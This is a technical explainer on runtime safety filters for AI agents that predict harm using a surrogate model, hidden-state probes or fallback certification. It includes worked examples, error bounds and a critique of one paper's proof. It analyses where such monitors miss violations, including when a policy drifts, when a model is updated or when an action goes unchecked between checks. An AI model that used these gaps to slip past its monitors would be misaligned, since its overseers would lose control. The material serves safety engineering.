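# Safety filters that judge a surrogate model's predictions instead of the deployed policy

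## How a predictive safety filter works and where the surrogate enters

A runtime safety filter checks each action an AI system proposes before it takes effect, then passes, changes or replaces it. The idea comes from control engineering. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) presents it as a way to bring new, hard-to-verify controllers into service sooner, because engineers can design the safety mechanism separately and design the main controller for performance. A predictive filter decides by forecasting what will follow the action. Many filters make that forecast with a surrogate, a model that stands in for the real system and is easier to run, so the forecast may differ from what actually happens.

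Suppose an office assistant built on a language model is collecting documents for a project team. It has found a payroll file in a restricted folder and proposes to move it into the team's workspace folder. Before the command runs, a small language model writes many possible continuations of the session, each containing the assistant's next three commands and the file system's replies. A judge, which may be another model or a set of rules, marks whether confidential data has left the company in each continuation. If it has in fewer than 5 percent of them, a gate allows the move. Otherwise the gate blocks it and the session pauses for a person.

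*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar case to explain why checking one action at a time is not enough. Finding a file, moving it and creating a sharing link can each look routine, and the leak is only noticeable when someone reads the steps together.

### The parts of a filter

In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) review methods from robotics and find the same three parts in very different designs. A monitor checks whether the proposed action is safe. A fallback is the behaviour the system can switch to if the action is unsafe, such as braking. An intervention rule turns the monitor's output into a decision. In the payroll case, the small model and the judge together form the monitor, the pause is the fallback, and the 5 percent gate is the intervention rule. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) apply this structure to language-model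 agents in general.

The monitor has to look ahead because a state can be harmless now and still make failure unavoidable. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has hit nothing yet but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. Some monitors use a function that scores how close each state is to unavoidable failure. Others simulate possible futures step by step from the current state. The surrogate is easiest to see in monitors that simulate, but a scoring function learned from simulated futures will also reflect the simulator's errors.

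Language models usually fall back on refusal, which can be the wrong choice when doing nothing allows harm. Pandya and colleagues give the example of an agent steering a car towards an obstacle at high speed, where declining to act causes the crash. A milder case arises with file operations when the workspace folder already has a public link. Pausing leaves the folder's contents exposed, so the safe fallback would be to revoke the link.

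Filters also differ in how they intervene. In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) built a predictive safety filter for controllers that learn by trial and error. It searches for the command closest to the proposed one that still leaves a safe backup plan. That works for a steering angle, but a shell command has no obvious closest safe alternative, so filters for language-model agents tend to block the action, hold it for review or send it back for revision.

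The robot filter and the payroll filter also predict different things. A robot filter usually predicts whether the fallback would keep the system safe after the proposed action, and the engineer has the fallback and can simulate it. The payroll filter predicts what the agent itself will do next.

### Why not predict with the real system

Running the deployed model against the real file system would give the most faithful forecast, but some real actions cannot be undone. A public link that exists for ten seconds may cause a leak. *Speculate with Memory* (2026), which speeds up agents by starting predicted actions early, excludes write actions with irreversible effects for this reason. A sandbox solves part of the problem. *AOSpec* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) runs predicted commands in isolated copies of the environment, but it has to exclude any effect that the copy cannot contain.

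A small surrogate also saves time and money. Montgomery, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *ObsSpec*, measured an average of 1.69 seconds for a real tool call in a command-line task and 0.10 seconds for a small model's prediction of the output. Lin and colleagues report 25 milliseconds per check with a compact network, whereas look-ahead by a large language model often takes several seconds. In the main experiments of *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the same model served as agent and forecaster. Gating actions on its forecasts raised token use (tokens are units of text) from about 135,000 to 850,000 per task in digital workflows, a factor of 6.3. In simulated household tasks, the factor was 3.2.

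### Four ways a forecast can be wrong

If the payroll filter approves the move and the file ends up on the public web, the fault could be in any of four places.

The forecast may have started from the wrong **current state**. For example, the workspace folder may already have had a public link, created last month, that the session's text did not mention. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists fresh state estimates with justified uncertainty bounds among what a safety filter needs besides correct optimisation. The problem is common in software too. Chen and colleagues note that the output of many slow commands depends on files, running processes and resources that do not appear in the agent's context.

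Even if the agent does exactly what the small model predicted, the file system may react differently, for instance by applying the folder's sharing settings to the new file. Montgomery and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to predict the output of shell commands, and it was exactly right in 66.4 percent of attempts. The rate was 80 percent for printing a file's contents and 48.5 percent for Python commands. An exact match is a stricter test than a filter needs, since some errors, such as a wrong timestamp, are harmless.

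**The policy's later actions.** The small model may predict that the agent will stop after the move, when the agent instead creates a link. *Speculate While You Reason* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the speculator–agent gap. On multi-step search questions, a 1.7-billion-parameter model matched the next tool call of a 4-billion-parameter agent from the same family 14.7 percent of the time. The agent's own model matched it 25.3 percent of the time when a stock sentence replaced its usual reasoning. So even the agent's own weights can behave like a different policy when a shortcut replaces the reasoning. Accuracy depends heavily on the task, and *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) reached up to 55 percent across games, e-commerce and web search. Accuracy also falls quickly as predictions extend further ahead. Chen and colleagues found that a predicted chain of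 commands matched the real one 20.9 percent of the time at one step, 2.4 percent at three and 1.2 percent at five.

These figures probably overstate the problem for a filter, because two different commands can be equally harmless. But they come from work on making systems faster, where a wrong prediction does little harm because the system compares it with what actually happened and discards it. A filter that approves an irreversible action based on a wrong prediction has no later check to catch the mistake.

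Even when the forecast is right in every detail, the judge may fail to count payroll data as confidential. Better forecasting does not fix this error. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) distinguish predicting a state from predicting its risk in *SafePred*, a guardrail for agents that operate computers.

### What the surrogate stands in for

A surrogate can replace the current state, the environment or the policy, and published systems combine these in different ways. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) runs the task policy inside a learned, compressed model of a video game. The later actions therefore come from the task policy itself, and the errors lie in the state and the environment. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) replaces the policy instead. Small models answer the user's prompt, and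 a guard reads their answers before the large model writes anything. No environment is involved, so the only mismatch is between the small models' behaviour and the large model's.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) replaces all three at once. It reduces each state to a list of true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the household robot is in the kitchen, and counts how often one such state follows another in recorded runs. In the paper's example, "stove off, robot in kitchen" led to "stove on" in 31 of 184 transitions. That count combines the robot's decision to cook and the stove's response to the switch, without separating them.

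For a filter like the payroll one, the stand-in for the policy is the hardest to deal with, yet the most developed theory concerns the environment. Wabersich and Zeilinger assume that the equations of motion contain unknown parameters. Hsu and colleagues write the next state as a function of the current state, the action and a disturbance, and the disturbance covers wind, motor wear and modelling error in general. This theory can still help, because what matters for safety is how states follow one another. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that the environment then moves to state s′. The chance of going from s to s′ is

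Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a),

where the sum runs over all actions. An error in π and an error in P both enter through this sum, so one can treat a mismatched policy as one more disturbance.

An engineer can often use physics to bound the wind, but there is no comparable bound on how far a language model's next command can be from a small model's prediction. Retraining the agent also changes this error.

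### Definitions and a small calculation

The deployed policy is the model or controller whose actions take effect, here the office assistant. The state is everything that determines what can happen next. For the assistant, that is the text of the session and the condition of the file system, which it sees only in part. For a model that only writes text, *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) treats each partial text as a state and each new token as a step. A rollout is one predicted continuation, step by step, and the horizon n is the number of steps it covers.

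The violation probability is the chance that at least one of the next n states is a violation, given that the system starts in state s, takes action a and then follows its policy. A filter estimates it by generating many rollouts and calculating the share that contain a violation. Zhao and colleagues test whether a forecast made now correctly labels the action at one particular later step, so their figures do not translate directly to this cumulative probability.

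The filter doesn't check steps beyond its finite horizon. The standard remedy in robotics is to accept only rollouts that end in a state the fallback can keep safe indefinitely, such as a robot at rest. An office assistant has no equally clear resting state.

The mismatch between two policies needs a unit of measurement, and the usual one is total variation distance. It is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event, which equals half the sum of the absolute differences over all outcomes. Suppose the payroll file is now in the workspace folder and the agent has only two possible next actions:

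| Next action | Deployed policy | Small model | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a public link | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Share inside the company | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.06 |

The total variation distance is half of 0.12, or 0.06. If the public link is the only possible violation and everything else in the forecast is right, the true violation probability is 0.08 and the filter's estimate is 0.02. The gate passes anything below 0.05, so it approves a move it should block. Extra rollouts would not correct this error, because they would only estimate the small model's 0.02 more precisely.

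The distance does not show whether the surrogate overestimates or underestimates the risk. A small model that gave the public link a probability of 0.14 would also be 0.06 away, and the gate would correctly block the move. The measure also counts disagreements unrelated to safety, such as what the agent names a folder. A designer who knows only that the distance is at most 0.06 must allow for a true risk of up to 0.06 above the estimate. This safety margin is useless here because, with a threshold of 0.05, even an estimate of zero would fail.

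### Guarantees and test scores

In Hsu and colleagues' version of a worst-case guarantee, the system never enters a failure state as long as every disturbance stays inside a bounded set. A probabilistic guarantee instead requires the system to stay safe with probability at least 1 − δ under an assumed distribution of disturbances, for some small δ that the designer chooses. Hsu and colleagues consider a probabilistic guarantee appropriate for a robot vacuum cleaner, but they are much more wary of it for cars, where extreme events are so rare that a statistical assessment can miss them.

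The period that the probability covers matters. Wabersich and Zeilinger require safety at all future times with a stated probability, while other methods limit the risk at each step separately. A 1 percent risk at each of 100 independent steps gives a 63 percent chance of at least one failure. By the same arithmetic, a gate that tolerates a 5 percent risk at every check provides very little assurance over a long session.

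Both kinds of guarantee depend on the monitor. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) extends the control-theory result to AI systems that interact with people. Its filter works with any fallback, as long as the monitor can accurately predict whether that fallback will succeed. A monitor that uses a surrogate may not predict this accurately, so the guarantee holds only if someone can bound the surrogate's error.

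An average test score is much weaker evidence, because it measures how often a filter was right on one set of tasks with one set of policies. It can also hide important failures. Zhao and colleagues tested seven prediction models on recorded agent runs and found that a model with fairly strong overall accuracy could still be weak at detecting risky cases, because most recorded actions were harmless. If 20 of 1,000 logged actions are harmful, a filter that approves everything is 98 percent accurate but catches none of them.

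## Choosing whose future to predict

The payroll filter uses policy prediction, which accepts an action if the violation probability stays below the threshold when the surrogate policy chooses the later actions. Robot filters more often use fallback certification, which accepts an action if the system would stay safe with the fallback taking over immediately afterwards. That test doesn't depend on the deployed policy's later actions. A mismatch between the surrogate and the deployed policy is therefore a serious problem for policy prediction but can be harmless for fallback certification under some conditions.

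### A backup plan that stays available

Wabersich and Zeilinger introduce their predictive safety filter with a simplified case in which the model of the environment is perfect. Their argument for this case explains why robotics favours fallback certification.

Taking action a in state s leads to the next state s′ = f(s, a). Let X be the set of acceptable states, and let T be a smaller terminal set within X from which a simple, known controller can keep the system in X forever. For a car, T could contain every state in which the car is stopped clear of traffic, and the controller would keep the brake on. A backup plan from s is a list of at most N actions that leads into T without leaving X, followed by the terminal controller from then on.

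At each step, the filter searches for a backup plan that begins with the proposed action. If it finds one, it stores the plan and lets the action through. If the search fails, it applies the next action from the plan it already has.

Suppose the filter has a valid backup plan at step k, and the policy proposes any action. The filter either finds a new valid plan that begins with this action or keeps the old plan, and then applies the first action of the plan it has. Because the model is perfect, the next state is the one the plan predicted, which lies in X. The rest of the plan starts from that state and still leads into T, so it is a valid backup plan at step k + 1, and the argument repeats. Therefore, if the filter has a valid plan at the start, the system never leaves X.

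The stored plan is necessary because a new search can fail even when the previous one succeeded. In *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018), Wabersich and Zeilinger use a counter to track the number of steps since the last successful search. The filter works through the stored commands until a search succeeds again or the terminal controller takes over. If the designer chooses a terminal set that the system never leaves under the terminal controller, the search always succeeds and the filter doesn't need the counter.

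The model can be inexact for some states and actions, as long as every backup plan stays within a region where the model is exact.

### What drops out and what remains

The proof assumes nothing about how the policy chooses its proposals. They could come from a half-trained network, a newly installed replacement model or, as Wabersich and Zeilinger point out, a person. The filter contains no surrogate of the policy, so the total variation distance between the policy and a surrogate is irrelevant. Much of the earlier work on safe reinforcement learning certified one particular policy. Wabersich and Zeilinger object that such a certificate applies only to that policy, and possibly only to a single task.

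Errors about the current state, the environment and the fallback remain. On a wet road, the brakes are weaker than the plan assumes. A car that has stopped in the fast lane of a motorway may not be safe. If the model is inexact, the next state differs slightly from the predicted one, so the rest of the stored plan starts from the wrong state. The robust version of the filter tightens its constraints to leave room for such errors.

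The proof also assumes that every action passes through the filter, so it does not cover an agent that can start a background process that deletes files between checks.

When the model is imperfect, the policy can still matter indirectly, because it determines which states the system visits. A new driving policy that takes corners faster will put the car in conditions where the tyre model may be poor. A bound on the model's error that holds in every reachable state covers this case, but an average error measured under the old policy does not.

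### A braking example

A car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a lorry parked 58 m ahead. The filter checks once a second. The driver, who is the deployed policy, proposes to hold this speed for another second. The driver can brake at 8 m/s². The fallback is an automatic brake that its designers limited to 5 m/s² to protect the traffic behind. Stopping from speed v at deceleration b takes v²/(2b) metres, so from 20 m/s the driver needs 25 m and the automatic brake needs 40 m.

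The policy-prediction filter uses a surrogate driver who starts to brake as soon as the second is over. The real driver waits one second longer.

| Who brakes | Distance left when braking starts | Distance needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate driver, as predicted | 38 m | 25 m | Stops 13 m short |
| Automatic brake, taking over after the action | 38 m | 40 m | Collision |
| Real driver | 18 m | 25 m | Collision |

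Policy prediction allows the action because the surrogate would stop the car in time. Fallback certification rejects it because the automatic brake, if applied after the action, would need 2 m more than the distance left. The filter brakes immediately instead, while the full 58 m is available, and the car stops 18 m short of the lorry.

A second later, the real driver again proposes to hold speed, and the policy-prediction filter checks the proposal. Even the surrogate would now crash after another second at this speed, so the filter rejects the action and triggers the automatic brake. But the car needs 40 m to stop and has only 38 m, so it hits the lorry at about 4.5 m/s.

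This result depends on the automatic brake being weak. If it could also reach 8 m/s², both filters would correctly pass the first action, because either could still stop the car a second later. The wrong forecast of the driver caused harm because it included hard braking that the filter could not carry out itself.

The same distinction applies to the payroll file. If the workspace folder is private, moving the file there is recoverable, because the filter can pause the session before the assistant creates a public link. If the folder already has a public link, the small model may predict that the assistant will revoke it in the next step. If the assistant does something else, a filter that can only pause the session cannot revoke the link itself.

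### The case for predicting the policy

Suppose the driver in the example intends to move into the empty lane beside the lorry. A filter that predicts this correctly lets the car continue, but one that can only certify braking has to slow it down, even though the driver would have passed the lorry easily. So when the fallback is much less capable than the policy, fallback certification intervenes more often than policy prediction and interrupts many actions that would have ended well.

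With a strong fallback, a policy-prediction filter can instead be the more restrictive of the two. Pandya and colleagues describe the ideal filter as the least restrictive one, which intervenes only when the next action would make failure unavoidable. Such a filter leaves even a reckless driver in control until the last moment the fallback still works. A policy-prediction filter would intervene as soon as it predicted the crash, which might be several seconds earlier.

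Policy prediction is also useful when nobody knows a reliable fallback. For example, an agent may be halfway through moving a company's orders from one database to another. Stopping leaves some orders in each database, undoing the work may lose orders that arrived in the meantime, and continuing may spread an error. A designer who can't certify any of these options as safe can still estimate how likely the agent is to lose data if it continues. Approximate model-based shielding of Atari agents works this way. The filter still has to do something when it rejects an action, but its estimate doesn't depend on that response being safe.

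### Is stopping a safe fallback for a language model?

For a model that only writes text, stopping looks like an ideal fallback because it is available after every token and requires no model of the environment. In the proof's terms, the terminal set contains every harmless text that has ended, so the backup plan from any harmless partial text is a single step. Fallback certification then needs no look-ahead. The filter only has to check whether the text stays harmless with the next piece added, and withhold that piece if it doesn't.

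The filter then depends entirely on the judge. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) notes that harmfulness often depends on the surrounding text, which makes it hard to give a single token a stable label. A set of instructions may not be recognisably dangerous until near the end, when the user has already read most of it. Stopping an answer early can also make it more dangerous, for example if it gives an adult dose of a medicine but breaks off before the warning about children.

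The fallback can also depend on the deployed model. If the serving software cuts off the output, the fallback is the same whichever model is running. But if the filter prompts the model to refuse, the fallback is part of the deployed policy, and retraining can change it.

For agents that act on the world, whether inaction is safe depends on what happens in the meantime. Besides the car that crashes when its agent declines to steer, Pandya and colleagues describe a shopping agent whose cart exceeds the user's $50 budget and who can remove at most five items before checkout. If the agent refuses to click, the purchase still goes through. Pandya and colleagues define failure by outcomes such as a collision or an overspent budget. Most guardrails for language models instead judge the wording of an output or its immediate effect, so they would not flag a polite refusal.

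### Learning a fallback

Pandya and colleagues train a model called ReGuard to act as both monitor and fallback. The method starts from a margin ℓ(s), which measures how far state s is from failure and is negative once failure has occurred. For the shopping agent, the margin is the budget minus the cart total. For the car, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. The safety value of a situation is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it makes the best possible effort to stay safe:

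V = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ(s_t)).

If V is negative, no policy can prevent failure. A related function Q(z, a) gives the value of taking action a first, where z is the agent's record of what it has observed and done. The filter passes the proposed action if its Q is positive. Otherwise it uses the action with the highest Q instead.

Training uses the rule

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(s′) + γ · min{ℓ(s′), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′)},

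where s′ and z′ describe the situation after the action and γ is 0.99. The minimum keeps the worst margin along the path, because a later recovery does not cancel a crash. The maximum assumes the best available action at each later step. Setting γ slightly below 1 makes repeated updates converge. For driving, Pandya and colleagues added a term for reaching the goal, since a car that only avoided obstacles might never arrive.

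They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model and used its output score for each token as that token's Q. Training for safety alone could have made the output gibberish, so they allowed only the most likely tokens that together made up 90 percent of the original model's probability. A simulator supplied the true outcomes. Training took 66 hours on one graphics card for driving and 150 hours for shopping.

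In the driving test, the model reads a text description of the car's position and chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight. With ReGuard choosing every action, the car reached the goal safely in 77.3 percent of runs and failed in 18.8 percent. The best of the prompted general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, succeeded in 39.5 percent. A controller given the true physical state instead of the text succeeded in 85.2 percent. All the prompted models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may be smaller with current ones.

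The monitor correctly passed 99 percent of the actions after which ReGuard's own fallback kept the car safe, but it rejected only 56 percent of those after which the fallback failed. In passing the other 44 percent, it overestimated the fallback's ability to recover, which is the kind of error that the stored-plan proof assumes does not occur.

ReGuard also worked as a filter around three language models of increasing size, without retraining, and achieved the highest success rate with each. The main comparison was with a version of Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, that Pandya and colleagues had trained to recognise when the next action would cause a failure. Its fallback was to stop, which ended the simulation. Only for that reason did it have the lowest failure rate, and the cars reached the goal no more often than without it. Replacing the stop with a good recovery policy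 hardly helped, because the classifier detected danger only one step ahead and usually intervened too late. A fallback is therefore of little use unless the monitor predicts what that fallback can still achieve.

In a further test, the guardrail had the correct manoeuvre in its prompt but could only advise a simulated driver, which was another language model. Its advice raised the rate of safe arrivals from 44.9 to 64.2 percent. When the driver did the opposite of any advice that didn't sound urgent, the rate rose only from 26.4 to 41.6 percent. The fallback here depends on the driver's decisions, so certifying it requires predicting how the driver, whether a person or a model, will respond. Policy mismatch therefore matters again, this time for the driver's policy.

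The shopping results are much weaker evidence. ReGuard kept the cart within budget in seven of eight starting situations, the same as GPT-4o, while three small Llama models each did so in four or five. Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee for the learned guardrail, and training depends on reliable outcomes from a simulator. A simulator of a company's files, permissions and colleagues would be much harder to build than a driving simulator, and its errors would carry over into the learned fallback.

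### Reading the deployed model's own hidden states

A filter can also predict the deployed policy's behavior without a second policy model. It can use a probe, a small classifier that takes the deployed model's hidden states as input. Hidden states are the lists of numbers a language model computes for each token, and they may contain information about what it will write next. The prediction is then based on the deployed model's own computation, though the probe can still misinterpret it.

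Ant Group built SingProbe on this principle. It takes hidden states from three layers and gives a new risk score after every token. For Ling-3.0-flash, which has 124 billion parameters, the probe has about 5 million parameters and adds less than 0.5 percent to the time between tokens. On eight benchmarks of finished responses, its average F1 score was 0.873, compared with 0.860 for the best separate guard model. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

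Those benchmarks test whether a probe recognises harmful text that is already there. A second experiment tested whether it can predict harmful text. Ant Group took 500 user requests, each paired with the harmless beginning of a response, recorded the probe's score at the last token and let the model write eight continuations of each. Another guard model labelled the continuations. The share that became unsafe rose from about 2 percent in the group with the lowest scores to 43 percent in the group with the highest.

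The scores carry information about the future, but some of that information may be about the request alone. A question about weapons is more likely to lead to an unsafe answer whatever the model is currently computing. In a follow-up, Ant Group looked only at 16 cases in which the same beginning had led to both safe and unsafe continuations. For each case, it sampled 24 next passages of 64 tokens, scored them at the end and discarded the half with the highest scores. Among continuations of the remaining passages, 53 percent were unsafe, compared with about 76 percent after random discarding. This controls better for the request, although some of the 64-token passages may already have contained harmful text, which the probe would have detected without any forecasting. Value-filtered decoding also uses scores to choose among candidate continuations.

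*ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) makes the forecast much earlier. It uses the hidden states just after the first generated token to predict whether the complete response will be harmful. The method selects the most useful hidden-state values, averages those that behave alike, and passes the results to a small network that makes the prediction. In one test, this selection and averaging reduced 92,160 values to 648. Across five benchmarks, the F1 score ranged from 0.64 to 0.79 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.72 to 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. ForeSight had the best F1 in nine of the ten comparisons, even though several competing classifiers had access to the first ten tokens of the response.

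A deployed filter would likely perform worse than these results suggest. Wang and colleagues kept only responses on which three judge models agreed, which removed many difficult cases. And when they trained the predictor on one benchmark and tested it on the other four, the average F1 for Llama fell to between 0.42 and 0.59, depending on the training set.

A probe still needs a fallback. Ant Group tested one for a medical model that continues the answer instead of stopping or refusing. When the probe signals danger, the system compares the model with a copy trained to give bad medical advice and steers the next words away from what the copy prefers. This turned 12.6 percent of erroneous answers into safe ones and another 12.5 percent into uncertain ones, but 1.8 percent of the answers that had been safe were no longer safe. Because it leaves about three quarters of the errors in place, this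 fallback is far too unreliable to serve as the backup plan in the proof.

### The cost of being tied to one model

Probes require access to hidden states, which companies usually do not provide when they offer a model only through an online interface. A probe is also specific to one model. Ant Group had to train a separate SingProbe for each of 29 base models, whereas a guard that only reads text can be used with different models.

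Even an update to the same model can degrade a probe. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two language models, changed the models and tested the old probes in 2,520 combinations of model, task, update, layer and training run. The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. When the model's weights were stored at lower precision, AUC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9 percent of cases. After fine-tuning with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of additional weights, it fell that far in 43 percent. Probes for personal data were the most fragile.

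In Duan's tests, realigning the new model's hidden states with the old ones, without new labels, restored all 111 degraded probes that needed it. The information had survived the update but had moved within the hidden states. However, AUC does not measure how a probe performs at a fixed threshold, which a filter needs. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) compared the alarms of unchanged probes on the same prompts before and after an update. For the same amount of training, safety fine-tuning shifted the probes' error rates at a fixed threshold more than general fine-tuning did. A developer who retrains a model to make it safer therefore has particular reason to recheck the probe.

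Updating a model can also change what a forecasting probe should predict, and realignment does not solve this problem. Duan tested probes that classify prompts, and a prompt about someone's home address is still about a home address after an update. ForeSight makes predictions about the model's future response. If fine-tuning makes the model comply with requests it used to refuse, the correct forecast for the same prompt changes, and someone has to collect new responses to check whether the probe is still right.

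| Approach | What it predicts | What must be accurate | What a policy update invalidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy prediction with a surrogate | Whether the deployed policy will cause a violation within n steps | The surrogate policy, the environment model, the current state and the judge | The measured mismatch between surrogate and policy, and any margin based on it |
| Fallback certification | Whether the fallback can keep the system safe after the proposed action | The environment model, the current state, the fallback, its terminal set and the definition of a violation | Nothing, if the error bounds hold in every state the new policy can reach and the fallback is separate from the policy; otherwise, error rates measured under the old policy and any fallback that the policy itself carries out |
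| Probe on the deployed model's hidden states | Whether the model's output will become harmful | The probe and the labels used to train it; for agents, also its forecast of how the environment will respond | The probe and its threshold, until someone has tested them on the new model |

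## Bounding the violations a mismatched surrogate can miss

If the surrogate and the deployed system differ by at most a known amount at each step, the simulation lemma bounds the gap between the predicted and true violation probabilities.

### The basic bound

Let p be the true probability of a violation within the next n steps, and let q be the surrogate's prediction. Write T(s′ | s) for the chance that the deployed system moves from state s to state s′ in one step, and T̂(s′ | s) for the surrogate's version. Their total variation distance in state s is

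d(s) = ½ Σ |T(s′ | s) − T̂(s′ | s)|,

where the sum runs over all next states s′. The state also records whether a violation has already happened, so a violated run stays violated.

The proof replaces the surrogate with the deployed system one step at a time. Let p_k be the violation probability of a hybrid that follows the deployed system for the first k steps and the surrogate for the other n − k. Then p_0 = q and p_n = p, so

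p − q = (p_1 − p_0) + (p_2 − p_1) + … + (p_n − p_{n−1}).

Take any one of these differences, p_k − p_{k−1}. Both hybrids follow the deployed system for k − 1 steps, so they reach each state s with the same probability. They take step k differently, and after that both follow the surrogate. Let v(s′) be the chance that a run in state s′ ends up violated if the surrogate takes over from there. Then

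p_k − p_{k−1} = E[ Σ (T(s′ | s) − T̂(s′ | s)) · v(s′) ],

where E averages over the states s that the deployed system reaches after k − 1 steps. Since v lies between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when v is 1 wherever T exceeds T̂ and 0 everywhere else. In that case it equals d(s). By the same reasoning it is never below −d(s). Adding up the n differences gives

|p − q| ≤ E[d(s_0)] + E[d(s_1)] + … + E[d(s_{n−1})] ≤ n · d_max,

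where s_k is the state after k steps and d_max is the largest distance in any state.

These averages are over states the deployed system visits. Swapping the steps in the opposite order gives the same bound, but with averages over states in the surrogate rollouts that the filter already generates.

To split the per-step distance into policy error and environment error, imagine an intermediate system with the deployed policy and the surrogate's environment. It differs from the deployed system only in the environment and from the surrogate only in the policy, so

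d(s) ≤ ½ Σₐ |π(a | s) − π̂(a | s)| + Σₐ π(a | s) · d_env(s, a).

The policy error is the distance between the deployed policy π and the surrogate policy π̂. The environment error is the average of d_env(s, a) over the deployed policy's actions, where d_env(s, a) is the distance between the real and predicted reactions to action a.

For the payroll filter, the proposed move and the three commands after it make four steps. The move is the same in both systems, so it has no policy error. Suppose the policy error is 0.06 at each later command, as in the earlier table, and the environment error is 0.01 at every step. The bound is then 3 × 0.06 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.22. If the small model predicts a leak in 2 percent of continuations, the true rate could be as high as 24 percent.

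### How nearly a system can reach the bound

Consider a system with two states, safe and violated. The real system moves from safe to violated with probability 0.00125 at each step, while the surrogate predicts that this never happens. Over 20 steps the true violation probability is 1 − 0.99875²⁰, or 0.0247. The surrogate predicts 0, so its error is 0.0247, just under the bound of 0.025.

The bound is looser when the errors are large. With a probability of 0.05 per step, the true figure over 20 steps is 0.64 and the bound is 1. One can remove this slack by running both systems with shared randomness, so that they take the same step as often as possible. While they are still together, they separate at the next step with probability at most d_max. They therefore stay together for all n steps with probability at least (1 − d_max)ⁿ, which gives

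|p − q| ≤ 1 − (1 − d_max)ⁿ.

The two-state system meets this limit exactly, so improving the limit requires knowing more than the worst distance. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel, 2024) proves a similarly tight result for errors in predicted reward. The refinement hardly matters for a filter, because a bound near 1 is useless in either form.

### Approximate model-based shielding

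Researchers in reinforcement learning call a runtime safety filter a shield. In *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) built one for Atari games and justified it with the simulation lemma. Their shield needs labels for the states that count as violations, such as crashing or running out of oxygen, but not the rules of the game.

The surrogate is DreamerV3, a neural network that learns a compressed model of the game from screen images. Two policies learn inside this model. The task policy maximises the score, and the backup policy minimises the predicted penalty for violations.

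Before each action, the shield starts 512 rollouts from the current state with the proposed action. The task policy chooses the later actions, and the model predicts what follows for 15 steps. The shield adds up each rollout's predicted cost, discounting later costs slightly. Two other networks estimate the cost beyond step 15, which extends the horizon to 30. A rollout counts as safe if its total cost is lower than the cost of a single violation at the end of the horizon.

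The action passes if the share of safe rollouts is at least 1 − Δ + ε, where Δ is the violation probability the designer tolerates and ε is the allowance for error in the estimate. Otherwise the backup policy acts. Goodall and Belardinelli set Δ to 0.1 and ε to 0.09, so at most 5 of the 512 rollouts (1 percent) may be unsafe.

They trained agents with and without the shield for 10 million steps on five games:

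| Game | Violations without shield | Violations with shield | Best score without | Best score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

The shield reduced violations in every game, by 21 to 97 percent, with almost no loss of score. But each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance. In Enduro, an older algorithm called Rainbow had only 108,000 violations without a shield. The totals also include early training, when the model and the backup policy had learned very little.

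### A missing factor of two

Theorem 2 of the paper says how accurate the model must be and how many rollouts the shield needs. Suppose that the per-step distance is at most ε/n in every state. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the shield's estimate is within ε of the true probability, provided that the number of rollouts m satisfies

m ≥ (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ).

The proof splits ε evenly between the mismatch and sampling error. The sampling half is sound because, by Hoeffding's inequality, the average of m rollouts differs from its expected value by η or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2mη²), and setting η = ε/2 gives the formula.

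The claim that mismatch uses at most half the allowance doesn't follow. With a per-step distance of ε/n, the basic bound allows a mismatch of n · ε/n = ε, which is the whole allowance. The error comes from the factor of 1/2 in the definition of total variation distance. Goodall and Belardinelli show that the distance between the two state distributions is at most n times the per-step distance α, so the sum of absolute differences can be as large as 2αn. The proof uses αn for this sum, which makes the final bound αn/2 when it should be αn.

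The correct condition is a per-step distance of at most ε/(2n). For example, suppose ε = 0.05, n = 20, and the two-state system has a per-step distance of ε/n = 0.0025. The true violation probability is then 0.0488, but the surrogate predicts 0. This leaves 0.05 − 0.0488 = 0.0012 for sampling error, while the rollout formula assumes 0.025.

The proof has another gap because it compares the average state over the n steps instead of whole runs. In the two-state system with a distance of 0.00125, the average-state distributions differ by only 0.013, but the violation probabilities differ by 0.0247. The step-by-step replacement argument avoids this problem.

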